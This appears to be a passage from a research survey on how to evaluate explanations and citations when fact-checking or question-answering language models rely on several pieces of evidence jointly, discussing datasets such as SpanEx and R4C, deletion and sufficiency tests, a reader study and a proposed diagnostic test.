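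Xing and colleagues conclude that evidence selected by people leads to better explanations. But their human annotators scored GPT-4's explanations higher when the evidence was machine-selected. Even on the same sample of passages, GPT-4 as a judge ranked the explanations based on human-selected evidence higher, so the conclusion depends mainly on the automatic judges.

The test measures whether citations match the text around them. It cannot show how a system reached its verdict, because the model received the verdict before it wrote the explanation. An explanation of the film claim could cite A and B in the right places even if the verifier had used only B.

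The researchers also tried automatic judges that check whether one sentence of the explanation follows from one passage. These judges agreed with people much less than the language models did. Xing and colleagues attribute this to missing context, since a sentence may be hard to interpret alone. Another cause may be that some sentences rest on several passages jointly. "The film's director was born in Porto" follows from A and B together but from neither separately, so this kind of judge would reject both correct citations.

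### Two citations after one sentence

When an answer cites A and B after the same sentence, the second citation can mean that the sentence needs both sources or that B merely confirms what A already establishes. Citation scores do not resolve this ambiguity. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses a common rule under which a citation is precise if it meets two conditions:

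- All the cited sources together entail the statement.
- The source entails the statement alone, or the remaining sources no longer entail it when that source is removed.

The table applies this rule to the statement "The director of *The Glass Harbour* was born in Porto." L is a list of people from Porto that includes Valdo.

| Sources cited | Enough alone | Necessary | Precise |
|---|---|---|---|
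| A and B | Neither | Both | Both |
| C and D | Both | Neither | Both |
| A, B and L | None | Only A | Only A |

Conjunctive and redundant pairs both get a perfect score, but for opposite reasons. In the last row, neither B nor L counts as precise, although the statement needs one of them. The second condition already requires checking whether each source is enough alone and whether it is necessary, so an evaluator could distinguish these cases by reporting both results. This would explain how the sources support the statement but, as Mody points out, support does not show that the model relied on them.

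An earlier version of Mody's code omitted the first condition, so a source that entailed the statement alone received credit even if the full set of sources did not entail it. Correcting this changed the precision scores for 98 of 944 questions when the model answered from the uncompressed context. Conflicting evidence could explain why one source entails a statement that the full set does not. For example, B alone entails that Valdo was born in Porto, but B and E together may not. The entailment model's errors or its limit on input length could also cause this.

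Joint evidence becomes harder to trace when a system summarises the sources before answering. In Mody's experiment, citations to summaries by RECOMP, a compression method, had an average precision of 0.86 when checked against the summaries but only 0.12 when checked against the original sources. The second check looked for a single passage that entailed each summary sentence, so it would find no source for a sentence that correctly joined evidence from two passages. Some of the gap may come from the check, but the experiment does not show how much.

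### How a model decides to cite

Checking citations against their sources does not show why the model added them. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied this inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They gave the model simple questions, each with one document, and told it to add a citation only if it used information from the document. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one.

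They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. After each change, they measured whether the model preferred to begin a citation or end the sentence. The score is the share of the difference between the two runs that the change accounts for:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the model's preference for a citation under that condition. A score of 1 means the change fully restored the preference seen with the relevant document.

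The decision to cite depended heavily on matching names. When the document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question was about Uganda's capital, early layers marked "Uganda" in the question as a name that also occurred in the document. Copying the internal state at that word was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. Many components in the middle layers then contributed, and later layers raised the preference for a citation. The state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. The researchers conclude that a model may produce an answer and its citation through partly separate processes.

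The experiment may exaggerate the role of names because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was enough to tell the two conditions apart. A document about Uganda that did not mention its capital would be a harder test. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not establish how far the two processes overlap.

If name matching does drive citations, it would be especially a problem for multi-hop questions. The question "Where was the director of *The Glass Harbour* born?" includes the film's title, which appears in A, but no name that appears in B. A model that cited by matching names could omit B even if the answer came from it.

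The model answered 55% of 6,808 HotpotQA questions correctly but cited exactly the required documents for only 0.1% of the 6,808. Strengthening the components behind citations by 20% raised that share to 2.4%. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the count missed citations in other formats, such as "from Document 1". Even so, an incomplete citation from this model is weak evidence of which documents it used.

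Text that a model writes before its answer could be more informative, because the model takes that text as input when it generates the answer. Huang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 7B on two-hop questions are consistent with this, but they do not prove that the model followed its written steps. Van Dort and Heuss point to earlier research in which a model's stated reasoning did not match its computation.

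A researcher could test this directly by changing an intermediate step in the model's reasoning. Suppose the context also includes the sentence "Tomas Reen was born in Braga", and the model begins by naming Ines Valdo as the director. The researcher could replace her name with Reen's, leave the sources unchanged and let the model continue. If it answered "Braga", the written step would have affected the answer. If it still answered "Porto", it might have ignored the step, or it might have checked the name against A and corrected it.

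## Which connections do people mark, and which help readers?

People who judge a claim can mark the phrases they connected, and researchers can compare these marks with the words a model relied on. SpanEx, a dataset of such marks, records connections between a claim and its evidence but not between evidence sentences. Some multi-hop datasets record the second kind indirectly, as reasoning steps or sets of sentences. Less is known about whether seeing connections helps readers. In an experiment with 208 people, explanations that included connections did not change how often readers relied on an AI system's verdicts.

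### Marking pairs of phrases

Ray Choudhury and colleagues built SpanEx from 3,206 FEVER claims with their evidence and 3,865 sentence pairs from SNLI, 7,071 items in total. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. These three answers correspond to FEVER's verdicts.

Three professional annotators worked on every item. They received the correct label and looked for phrases that justified it. Each connection joins one phrase in the evidence or premise to one phrase in the claim or hypothesis, and it has one of three relations:

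- Synonyms mean the same thing, such as "two young children" and "two kids".
- Antonyms exclude each other, such as "one tan girl" and "a boy".
- A hypernym is the more general of two phrases, as "dinner" is compared with "French dinner".

When a hypernym links the claim and the evidence, the evidence must have the more specific phrase to support the claim. Evidence that workers joined for a French dinner supports the claim that they joined for a dinner, but evidence of a dinner is not enough to support a claim about a French dinner.

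The annotators marked high-level phrases, the longest that could hold a relation, and then any low-level phrases inside them, the shortest that still could. The researchers illustrate this with a premise, "Two women are running", that contradicts the hypothesis "Two men are walking":

| Level | Premise | Hypothesis | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Two women | Two men | Antonym |
| High | are running | are walking | Antonym |
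| Low | women | men | Antonym |
| Low | running | walking | Antonym |

The same scheme applies to fact-checking items. If the claim were "Ines Valdo was born in Braga" and the evidence were sentence B, which gives her birthplace as Porto, "Braga" and "Porto" would count as antonyms.

The researchers also set rules for each label. A refuted claim needs at least one antonym. In a supported claim, every word should be part of a synonym or of a phrase more general than its counterpart in the evidence. A claim with too little evidence needs a phrase that is more specific than the evidence or has no counterpart there. If an annotation broke these rules, the team sent it back for correction.

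### How far the annotators agreed

The annotators agreed much more about relations than about phrases. The table's first two columns give the share of all marked connections that all three annotators marked. The first column counts only connections with identical phrases, while the second counts those whose phrases had at least one word in common on each side. The last column gives the annotators' agreement on the relation when the phrases were identical, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

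| Phrases | Identical phrases | Overlapping phrases | Agreement on relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, low-level | 11% | 20% | 0.86 |
| SNLI, high-level | 24% | 65% | 0.85 |
| FEVER, low-level | 15% | 33% | 0.92 |
| FEVER, high-level | 33% | 68% | 0.71 |

The figures for relations are inflated because they cover only connections that all three annotators found. The rules also limited their choice of relations. For a supported claim, for example, the annotators could not use antonyms and could use hypernyms in only one direction.

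In FEVER, synonyms made up 4,412 of the 4,730 connections between high-level phrases that all three annotators marked identically. All three chose the same phrases for 47% of the high-level synonyms, but only 9% of the antonyms and 5% of the hypernyms.

Much of the disagreement about high-level phrases was over where they begin or end, since agreement roughly doubles when overlapping phrases count as matches. For low-level phrases, Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the annotators often gave complementary reasons. One person might justify the contradiction above with "women" and "men", and another with "running" and "walking". Either pair is enough, so an explanation that matches only one annotator's marks may still be correct.

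### Do models rely on the same phrases?

The researchers ran the deletion test on six fine-tuned models (four versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa). The annotations do not rank the connections, so the researchers could not remove the top-ranked ones first. They instead removed the marked phrases and divided each fall in probability by the number of words changed.

They compared the marked pairs with two baselines, random pairs of phrases from the two texts and half-random pairs that combined a marked phrase from one text with a random phrase from the other. With low-level phrases, pairs with the relation that should decide the label (such as antonyms for a contradiction) always had a larger effect than random pairs. These pairs also had a larger effect than half-random pairs, except in SNLI items whose premise implied the hypothesis.

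The results for high-level phrases were mixed. The table gives the average fall per word for antonyms:

| Items | Marked pairs | Half-random pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, contradiction | 0.088 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| FEVER, refuted | 0.045 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Ray Choudhury and colleagues suspect that the longer FEVER phrases contain many unnecessary words. High-level antonyms in FEVER average 6.5 tokens per phrase, compared with 2.5 for synonyms. The researchers matched the random phrases to the annotations by length. If they pooled all the relations when matching, many random phrases would be shorter than the antonyms, and dividing by length would favour the random ones.

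The team also ran a sufficiency test, which measured how accurate the models remained when given only the marked phrases. Across all three tests, the expected relation ranked first in 64% of cases, in the top half but not first in 31%, and in the bottom half in 5%.

These results show that the marked words often matter to the models, but not that the models combine them. Removing both "women" and "men" measures their total effect, which could be the sum of two separate effects. The half-random baseline helps show that both phrases matter, but measuring their interaction would also require removing each phrase alone.

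The models relied more on connections that all three annotators had marked than on those only one had marked. The researchers consider this a sign that people and models have similar biases. It may also be that some contradictions are obvious, so both people and models notice them.

Two versions of BERT relied least on the expected relations in refuted FEVER claims and in those without enough evidence. Their F1 scores were 86.2% and 87.2% on the full test set but 68.9% and 46.8% on the annotated items. The researchers treat this as further evidence that the annotations reflect how models reason. But the annotations justify the correct label, and these models must often have chosen another one. Removing phrases that justify "refuted" need not lower the probability of a different verdict, so the errors could explain the low reliance.

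### Finding phrase pairs in a model's attention

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also developed a method that extracts phrase pairs from a model without human annotations. It uses the model's attention weights and has five steps:

1. Choose the attention head, one of several parallel sets of weights in the model's last layer, that contributes most to the predicted label.
2. Treat every word as a node in a graph and every attention weight as a link, but keep only the links between the two texts.
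3. Divide the graph into communities, which are groups of words with stronger links among themselves than chance would produce. The Louvain algorithm does this by starting with each word in its own group and moving words between groups as long as the division improves.
4. Join neighbouring words in a community into phrases, and pair each phrase from one text with each phrase from the other.
5. Score each pair by adding up the attention weights between its words.

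The adjacency rule does not restrict this method, because each pair connects two separate texts. CLUE uses a similar method and also pairs one piece of evidence with another.

The researchers tested the three highest-scoring pairs for each item. When they kept only these pairs, the models stayed significantly more accurate than with random or half-random phrases. The sufficiency test also slightly favoured the method. In the deletion test, both baselines did much better, so the extracted pairs were often enough for the prediction but did not include everything that supported it.

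Redundant evidence could explain part of this result. If the method finds "women" and "men" but misses "running" and "walking", deleting the first pair leaves another contradiction in place. But redundancy does not explain why deleting random phrases had a larger effect. The random phrases may have been longer, or the strongest attention weights may have been on words the model did not need for its prediction.

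Some of the pairs make sense to a reader, such as "one tan girl" with "a boy", or "ocean waves" with "beach", but others do not, such as "feeling" with "is", or "while" with "watches". The method also does not identify the relation between the phrases, so a reader must work out whether they agree or conflict.

### The connections that SpanEx leaves out

SpanEx does not cover decisions that rest on several evidence sentences. The researchers discarded the 16.8% of FEVER items with more than one evidence sentence because explaining them would require marking connections between those sentences, which they left for future work. The figure matches the share of FEVER claims that need several sentences in combination, so the discarded items are probably those claims.

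Connecting each sentence to the claim would not be enough for these items. For the claim "The director of *The Glass Harbour* was born in Porto", an annotator could connect "the director of *The Glass Harbour*" to sentence A and "was born in Porto" to sentence B. Every word of the claim would then have a partner, as the rules for a supported claim require. But the annotator could make the same connections if sentence B were "Tomas Reen was born in Porto", which does not support the claim. A and B support the claim together only because both name Ines Valdo, and annotators cannot mark that connection in SpanEx.

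The same restriction applied within a single piece of evidence. FEVER evidence comes with the title of its Wikipedia page, and annotators could not connect the title to the sentence. In one example about Sabbir Khan, they connected his name in the claim both to the title and to the word "he" in the sentence. A reader can infer that "he" is Khan because both connections start from the same name. A reader can't make the same inference for the film claim, because that claim doesn't contain Valdo's name.

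### Reasoning steps and sets of sentences

Four years before SpanEx, Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019), in *R4C*, had recorded reasoning across several sentences. They collected three derivations for each of 4,588 HotpotQA questions. A derivation is a minimal list of steps, and each step consists of two entities and the relation between them. For a question about the birthplace of the film's director, the steps would be:

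1. Ines Valdo – is the director of – *The Glass Harbour*
2. Ines Valdo – was born in – Porto

The name in both steps shows how A and B fit together, and replacing Valdo with Reen in the second step would visibly break the chain. But annotators did not mark or label links between steps, so the connection is only implied. It can also be missing, as when a question asks whether Valdo and Reen were born in the same city and the answer is no. The two steps then share no name, and the derivation does not include the comparison.

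Derivations are more precise than marked sentences. One of HotpotQA's gold sentences states both that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band, but only the second fact is needed. Inoue and colleagues tested whether two simple programs could recover the steps from the gold sentences. Extracting every relation gave an F1 score of 16.5 against the human derivations, and taking only the main statement of each sentence gave 55.4. New derivations by qualified crowd workers scored 75.6, so the right sentences alone did not fully determine the reasoning.

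The workers first had to answer the question themselves. Only 45 of 256 candidates passed the qualification test. Other workers then judged by majority vote that 95.2% of the derivations in the development set were enough to answer the question without the articles. Their individual judgments often differed, and agreement was only 0.263 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two experts checked 50 single steps, and both found that 48 of them followed from their source sentence.

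In R4C, people agreed more about the entities in a derivation than about the relations. New derivations scored 81.4 for entities and 70.0 for relations. In SpanEx, annotators agreed more about relations than about phrases. A likely reason for the difference is that SpanEx's annotators picked relations from a short list, while R4C's workers wrote their own and could describe the same fact as "is in" or "is located in".

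Fact-checking datasets usually record which sentences belong together, but not how they connect. *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020) introduced PolitiHop, for which annotators read articles by professional fact checkers on 500 claims. For each claim, they selected one or more sets of sentences, each sufficient for the verdict. Annotator agreement was 0.638 on the verdict but only 0.437 on the sentences.

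*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) provides more detail, because its annotators marked a minimal set of sentences for each part of a claim. For the claim that the director was born in Porto and studied in Lisbon, they would mark A and B for the first part and A and H for the second. These sets show that A has two separate roles, which a tree cannot do. A reader still has to find the name that joins the sentences in each set.

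Other datasets have a known structure because researchers built it into the questions or claims. MuSiQue's questions are chains of simpler ones, and Jiang and colleagues say HoVer's claims have reasoning graphs of various shapes. These structures show how the facts fit together, but not which connections a reader would mark.

Researchers have also used language models to draw such graphs. In *Beyond Context Length* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra each received 6,550 questions with correct answers and numbered evidence statements, and reconstructed the steps from evidence to answer. The two models' graphs had the same depth for 65.6% of the questions, and the rank correlation between the depths was only 0.48. Graphs of equal depth can still connect different statements. Because the models were given the correct answers, their graphs show possible derivations, not how another model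 reached its answer.

Experts' written reviews also show which connections they chose to explain, though they may have made others without writing them down. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compares language models' reasoning with published expert reviews of 84 false scientific claims. One author selected the part of each review that explains why the cited study does not support the claim.

### What readers did with explanations

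A connection that annotators mark may be of little use to someone reading an explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how 208 people used evidence and explanations to judge an AI system's verdicts. Each participant saw eight claims from the fact-checking dataset DRUID. With each claim, they saw a verdict from the language model Qwen2.5 14B, the model's certainty as a percentage, and buttons that opened two evidence documents. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and half had a certainty above 50%.

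The researchers divided the participants into three groups:

- 70 people read uncertainty explanations, which the researchers generated with CLUE. These described how agreements and conflicts in the evidence affected the model's certainty.
- 69 people read verdict explanations, which justified the verdict by citing the evidence.
- 69 people saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty.

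For each claim, participants had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. They also reported what they based the decision on.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Based decision on evidence | 65% | 71% | 68% |
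| Based decision on explanation | 59% | 61% | 34% |
| Usefulness of explanation (1–7) | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |

People used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, with or without an explanation. The groups showed no statistically significant differences in how often they used the verdicts, in confidence or in trust. Readers rated verdict explanations as more useful than the repeated verdict, but the advantage of uncertainty explanations was not significant.

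Participants who weren't given an explanation were much more likely to open every document. Warren and colleagues infer that the explanations often contained enough information to make a decision. People who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less, although both correlations were small.

Some participants commented that the uncertainty explanations were contradictory and confusing. Others found it helpful when an explanation did not match the evidence, because the mismatch exposed a mistake in the system's reasoning. Participants needed ready access to the documents to notice this. In earlier studies that linked to external sources, people opened far fewer of them than in this study.

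### Did the connections help?

The experiment cannot show whether connections help readers, because no two groups differed only in whether they saw connections. The researchers instructed the model to discuss three connections between phrases, including one between the two documents, in both types of explanation. The control group saw no explanation of the evidence, so any benefit of reading one could have come from its summary of the evidence.

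Only two of the eight final uncertainty explanations also linked the first document to the second. One concerned the claim that Lagan Valley is among the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland. It combined a statement that the valley lies between Belfast and Lisburn with a statement that Lisburn and Castlereagh is the least densely wooded council. This resembles the connection between A and B, but readers did not need it because the second document also stated directly that Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas.

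Other items had redundant evidence. For the claim that a satanic-themed hotel was opening in Texas, both documents reported that the hotel was not real. With two short documents, readers could also find most connections themselves. Connections might be more useful when a verifier receives 40 pieces of evidence and needs two that are far apart.

Errors in an explanation can make its connections harder to check. In an item about football captains' armbands, the uncertainty explanation attributed three quotations from the second document to the first, so a reader who opened only the first would not have found them.

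The choice of task also affects what a study can measure. In a pilot study, volunteers asked to judge whether the claims were true often read the evidence and ignored the AI system. Warren and colleagues therefore asked participants to decide whether to use the system's verdict, and added the time limit. This suited their interest in reliance, but the answers do not show whether people understood how the pieces of evidence fit together.

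The twelve readers who ranked CLUE's explanations also compared complete texts, so their preferences do not isolate the effect of the connections either. A more direct test would give two groups the same evidence with the same highlighted phrases, but show the connections to only one group. Participants would then predict what the verifier's verdict would be if one sentence were removed. Highlights alone do not distinguish the conjunctive sentences A and B from the redundant sentences C and D. If the group that saw the connections predicted more accurately, the connections would have helped.

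## How can an explanation of joint evidence be checked?

Researchers usually check an explanation by removing the evidence it names, by using it to predict the model's scores on partial inputs, or by comparing it with gold evidence. An explanation that misses or misstates how two pieces worked together can still do well on each of these checks. Some researchers avoid part of the problem by building a known interaction into the data, but so far only with words, symbols and questionnaire answers, not with evidence passages.

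### Removing or keeping the named evidence

The table shows the results of the deletion and sufficiency tests for the film claim. The verifier's score, v, is 0.9 with all the evidence and 0.1 with none.

| Explanation names | Fall in v after deletion | v with only these pieces |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 |
| C and D | 0.8 | 0.9 |

When the verdict needs both A and B, the deletion test gives the same result whether an explanation names one or both, so only the sufficiency test shows that one is missing. When either C or D is enough, an explanation that correctly names C as enough for the verdict fails the deletion test, because D is still in the input. The same explanation gets a perfect score on the sufficiency test, even though it leaves out D.

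The two complete pairs have identical results on both tests, so a researcher also has to test each piece separately. If the input contains only A and B, deleting A is the same as keeping B, so either test alone, applied to each piece and to both together, gives all four values in the interaction formula.

When the input contains evidence besides the pair being tested, the deletion and sufficiency tests measure different things, because the deletion test keeps the other evidence and the sufficiency test removes it. If C is also in the list, the deletion test misses the interaction between A and B, while the sufficiency test reveals it. The two birthplaces in B and E conflict only when A is present, so the sufficiency test misses that interaction and the deletion test reveals it.

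Even together, the two tests can miss an interaction. Answering the question about Billy Giles requires three facts, P, Q and R. Suppose the list also includes a passage, X, that states the whole answer. Deleting P, Q or both changes nothing because X remains, and keeping only P, Q or both is not enough to answer the question because R is missing. The interaction between P and Q appears only when R is present and X is absent. To rule out such cases, a researcher would have to test the pair with every subset of the other evidence.

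Published tests often replace group scores with single-word scores before deleting any words. Ju and colleagues divided each group's score equally among its words and then removed the words with the highest scores. This makes trees comparable with methods that score single words. But if a tree gives A and B a joint score of 0.8, each ends up with 0.4, just as if they were independent pieces of evidence that scored 0.4 each.

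### Several copies of one fact

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often redundant evidence makes the deletion test fail. The questions were about long PDF documents, in which a sentence may restate a number from a chart. Each model received six pages containing the gold evidence and at least one other copy of the same fact. The researchers first covered only the gold evidence with grey boxes (or masked it in the text version), then did the same with every copy they had found. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

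| Model | Answers tested | Gold evidence covered | All copies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3 8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B, text only | 25 | 76% | 20% |

For 41% to 56% of these answers, deleting only the gold evidence would not have revealed that the model depended on the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers. The samples are small, and the researchers selected the items instead of drawing them at random. With InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the fact sometimes remained visible elsewhere on the page, which probably made the measured effect too small.

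Redundancy also affected single-piece scores. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on the text model, the gold passage received about a third of the score it got without copies. All the copies together received about as much as a single gold passage normally would.

Deleting every copy of a fact shows whether an answer depends on it, but Yuan and colleagues point out that this cannot show which copy the model read. The same limit applies to C and D. Testing all four combinations of keeping or deleting them shows that either sentence is enough, but no deletion test would show whether the verifier read C and ignored D.

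Finding the copies is also difficult. The researchers used a vision-language model to search for passages that state the same fact, then covered everything it found. This closed 78% of the gap between covering only the gold evidence and covering every known copy, although the search found only about half of the pages with copies.

### Predicting scores under random masks

Kang and colleagues judged SPEX mainly by R², which measures how well a formula predicts the model's score, v, when random sentences are missing. This check doesn't need gold evidence. A formula with a high R² on new masks describes how the score varies over many partial inputs, but it may still lack an important interaction.

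The film example shows how much a formula can leave out. The best linear formula for A and B gives each sentence 0.4 and is off by 0.2 on every subset, so its mean squared error is 0.04. The variance of v over the four subsets is 0.12, which gives

R² = 1 − 0.04 / 0.12 ≈ 0.67

The result for C and D is the same. So a formula with no interaction can account for two thirds of the variation even when the two sentences do not have separate effects that add up.

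Interactions among more pieces are easier to miss. Suppose k pieces add c to the score, but only when all of them are present. If a random mask keeps each piece half of the time, all k are present with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the variance due to their joint effect is

c² × 2⁻ᵏ × (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)

This variance is 0.19c² for two pieces but only 0.03c² for five. Suppose one sentence raises v from 0.1 to 0.5 by itself, and five others add another 0.4 only when all five are present. A formula that includes only the first sentence has an R² of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0048), or about 0.89. With all the evidence present, however, it predicts 0.51 when the true score is 0.9, so it leaves out half of the evidence's effect on the verdict the user wants explained.

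Reporting the error on the full input, and on inputs that lack only a few pieces, would expose this omission.

### Comparing an explanation with gold evidence

How well an explanation agrees with gold evidence depends on both whether it describes the model correctly and whether the model used the evidence that people marked. For the film claim, the gold evidence is A and B.

| Verifier used | Explanation reports | Faithful | Agrees with gold |
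|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | Yes | Yes |
| A and B | B | No | Only partly |
| B | B | Yes | Only partly |
| B | A and B | No | Yes |

If the verifier used B alone as a shortcut, comparing explanations with gold evidence favours the unfaithful explanation. One remedy is to run the DiRe test first and make this comparison only on questions that the model could not answer from disconnected facts.

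A flat list of gold evidence also doesn't show whether a reader needs every piece or only one of them, which is part of Sanchez and Yu's objection to the HotpotQA comparison. Yuan and colleagues often found this ambiguity in MMDocRAG, a dataset in which systems cite passages and images from a list of candidates. In 46% of 196 questions, some gold pieces repeated one another. In 28%, a piece outside the gold evidence supplied a necessary fact by itself. A language model made these annotations, and two people checked a sample.

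MMDocRAG's standard score rewards a system for citing every gold copy of a fact and penalises it for citing only one, even if that one is sufficient. Giving credit for equivalent evidence moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 9th to 19th among 91 systems and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 14B from 20th to 4th. The same scoring rule could penalise an explanation method that reports C without D.

Gold evidence can also record links. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses prompts in which people marked pairs of words that belong together, such as "not" and "bad" in a travel review, and measures how highly these pairs rank among a model's interactions. A method scores well if it finds the right links, but a pair can also rank low because the model did not use that link.

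### Unnatural inputs

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) point out in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* that a model may behave erratically on an input unlike anything in its training data. Deleting text can produce such an input, so the model's score can change because the input is odd, even if the deleted text contained nothing the model needed.

Gaps in the text can create an apparent interaction between irrelevant sentences. Suppose removing either sentence leaves a gap that lowers the score v from 0.9 to 0.7, and removing both lowers it no further. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.7 = +0.2, so the sentences look conjunctive. If removing either one alone has no effect but removing both lowers v to 0.7, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.7 = −0.2, and the same sentences look redundant.

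Removing a whole sentence from a list of evidence is less risky than removing a word from a sentence. A retriever could easily have returned A without B, so the verifier has probably seen similar inputs in training.

To check whether a model's answer changed only because the shortened input was unfamiliar, researchers can remove irrelevant text of the same length instead. When Yuan and colleagues covered extra random text, the share of correct answers changed by less than five percentage points. Jumelet and Zuidema mention another approach, retraining the model on inputs with the important parts removed. This makes the shorter inputs familiar, but the retrained model may rely on different evidence, so its behaviour does not necessarily explain the original verdict.

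### Words, word pairs and phrase pairs under one protocol

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared explanations that score single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases. Each pair linked the claim to the evidence in FEVER, or the premise to the hypothesis in SNLI. The researchers made 12 comparisons, using two models (BERT and BART), three ways of calculating the scores, and the two datasets.

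Phrase pairs contain more words than single-word explanations, so removing the same number of items would give them an advantage. The researchers therefore counted the distinct words in the top phrase pairs and took the same number of words from the other explanations. They applied four kinds of test:

- **Faithfulness.** How often does the predicted label change in the deletion and sufficiency tests?
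- **Agreement with people.** Do the selected words or pairs match human annotations?
- **Simulatability.** Can a second model predict the first model's output more accurately when it receives the explanation?
- **Complexity.** Are the scores concentrated on a few items or spread over many?

No type of explanation was best on every test. In the deletion test, single words were best in seven comparisons and word pairs in five. In the sufficiency test, phrase pairs were best in seven and single words in three, although both kinds of pair had trouble beating random words on FEVER. Phrase pairs also agreed better with human annotations than single words did. They were the most useful to the second model in nine comparisons, improving its F1 score by up to 7.9 points.

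These results help a researcher choose what to display, but they don't show that the pairs are right. For the deletion and sufficiency tests, Sun and colleagues reduced every pair to a set of words. In the SNLI example with two women running and two men walking, the correct pairs are "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking". An explanation that paired "women" with "walking" and "men" with "running" would contain the same four words and get the same score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same findings from the same framework, so it doesn't show whether the pairs are right either.

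One way to test the links that a method finds between phrases would be to keep the same phrases but pair them differently. If the links are real, the original pairs should interact more strongly than the new ones. The half-random baseline that Ray Choudhury and colleagues used for SpanEx is similar, but it replaces one phrase with different text, so it changes the words as well as the link.

### Planting an interaction

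Another way to check an explanation method is to train a model on a rule the researchers wrote themselves. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial words to film reviews and online comments and let those words determine the label. Under one rule, a marker decided the label only if a second added word was also present. Under another, swapping the order of two markers reversed the label.

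The researchers then checked that their models had learned the rules. Models trained with the artificial words classified at least 99.7% of the synthetic test examples correctly, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as chance. The researchers also put single rule words into ordinary training examples, without changing the labels, so that incomplete pairs would not look unnatural.

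Some popular explanation methods did poorly even with simple rules. But Bastings and colleagues scored each method by how many of the rule's words it ranked at the top, so a method could get a perfect score without showing that the two words worked together.

Testing all four subsets does not fully reveal the order rule. Suppose the model is certain of the label when it sees both markers and guesses when either is missing. Then v is 1 with both markers and 0.5 otherwise, whichever order the markers are in. These values show that the model needs both markers, but showing that their order decides the label requires exchanging their positions.

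Jumelet and Zuidema scored the links themselves. They trained small neural networks to recognise strings that followed fixed rules, for example that the first two symbols must be identical. The networks reached 100% accuracy, including on strings with only a minimal violation, so they had probably learned the rules. For each symbol, the researchers ranked its interactions with all the others and checked the position of its true partner:

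score = average of [ rank of the true partner / (N − 1) ]

N is the length of the string, and ranks run from 0 for the weakest interaction to N − 1 for the strongest. Perfect rankings score 1 and random ones about 0.5. The methods' results varied widely, and some detected the rules only with particular settings. Jumelet and Zuidema also warn that methods that succeed on these small languages may not succeed on natural language.

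A good method should also report no interaction where none exists. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tests this for audits of how a language model's answers change with the attributes of a persona, such as gender identity and sexual orientation. It uses real answers to build datasets in which the attributes have separate effects but no interaction, so any interaction a method reports is a false alarm. It then shifts the answers for a few combinations of attributes by a known amount and measures how many of these planted interactions each method finds.

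### A test for two passages

A test with evidence passages could combine these ideas with the earlier changes to A and B that distinguish a connection from a shortcut. Each item would again ask where a film's director was born, with A, B and "Tomas Reen was born in Braga" in the context. Another twenty irrelevant sentences would make it impractical for an explanation method to try every subset of the sentences. Every item would use new invented names so that a model could not answer from memory.

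To remove a sentence, the researcher would replace it with an irrelevant one of similar length, which keeps the other sentences in place. The test needs 13 runs per item:

| Context | Runs |
|---|---|
| A and B both present | 2 |
| Only A | 2 |
| Only B | 2 |
| Neither | 1 |
| A names Reen as the director | 2 |
| B says Faro instead of Porto | 2 |
| A different irrelevant sentence in place of one already there | 2 |

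When there are two runs, the second swaps the positions of A and B. The researcher records the probabilities of "Porto", "Braga", "Faro" and no answer, because the probability of the original answer alone would not show what replaced it.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "Porto" needs A and B, and naming Reen changes the answer to "Braga" | The model used the director's name to choose the birthplace |
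| "Porto" needs A and B, but naming Reen leaves "Porto" | The model needed both sentences but did not follow the name |
| "Porto" is as likely with B alone as with both | The model did not need A |
| "Porto" is likely with neither | Something else gives the answer away, so the item is unsuitable |
| "Porto" remains after B changes to Faro | The model did not take the birthplace from B |
| The results differ between the two orders | The way the model used the sentences depends on their positions |
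| Changing an irrelevant sentence has a similar effect | The differences may come from disturbing the input |

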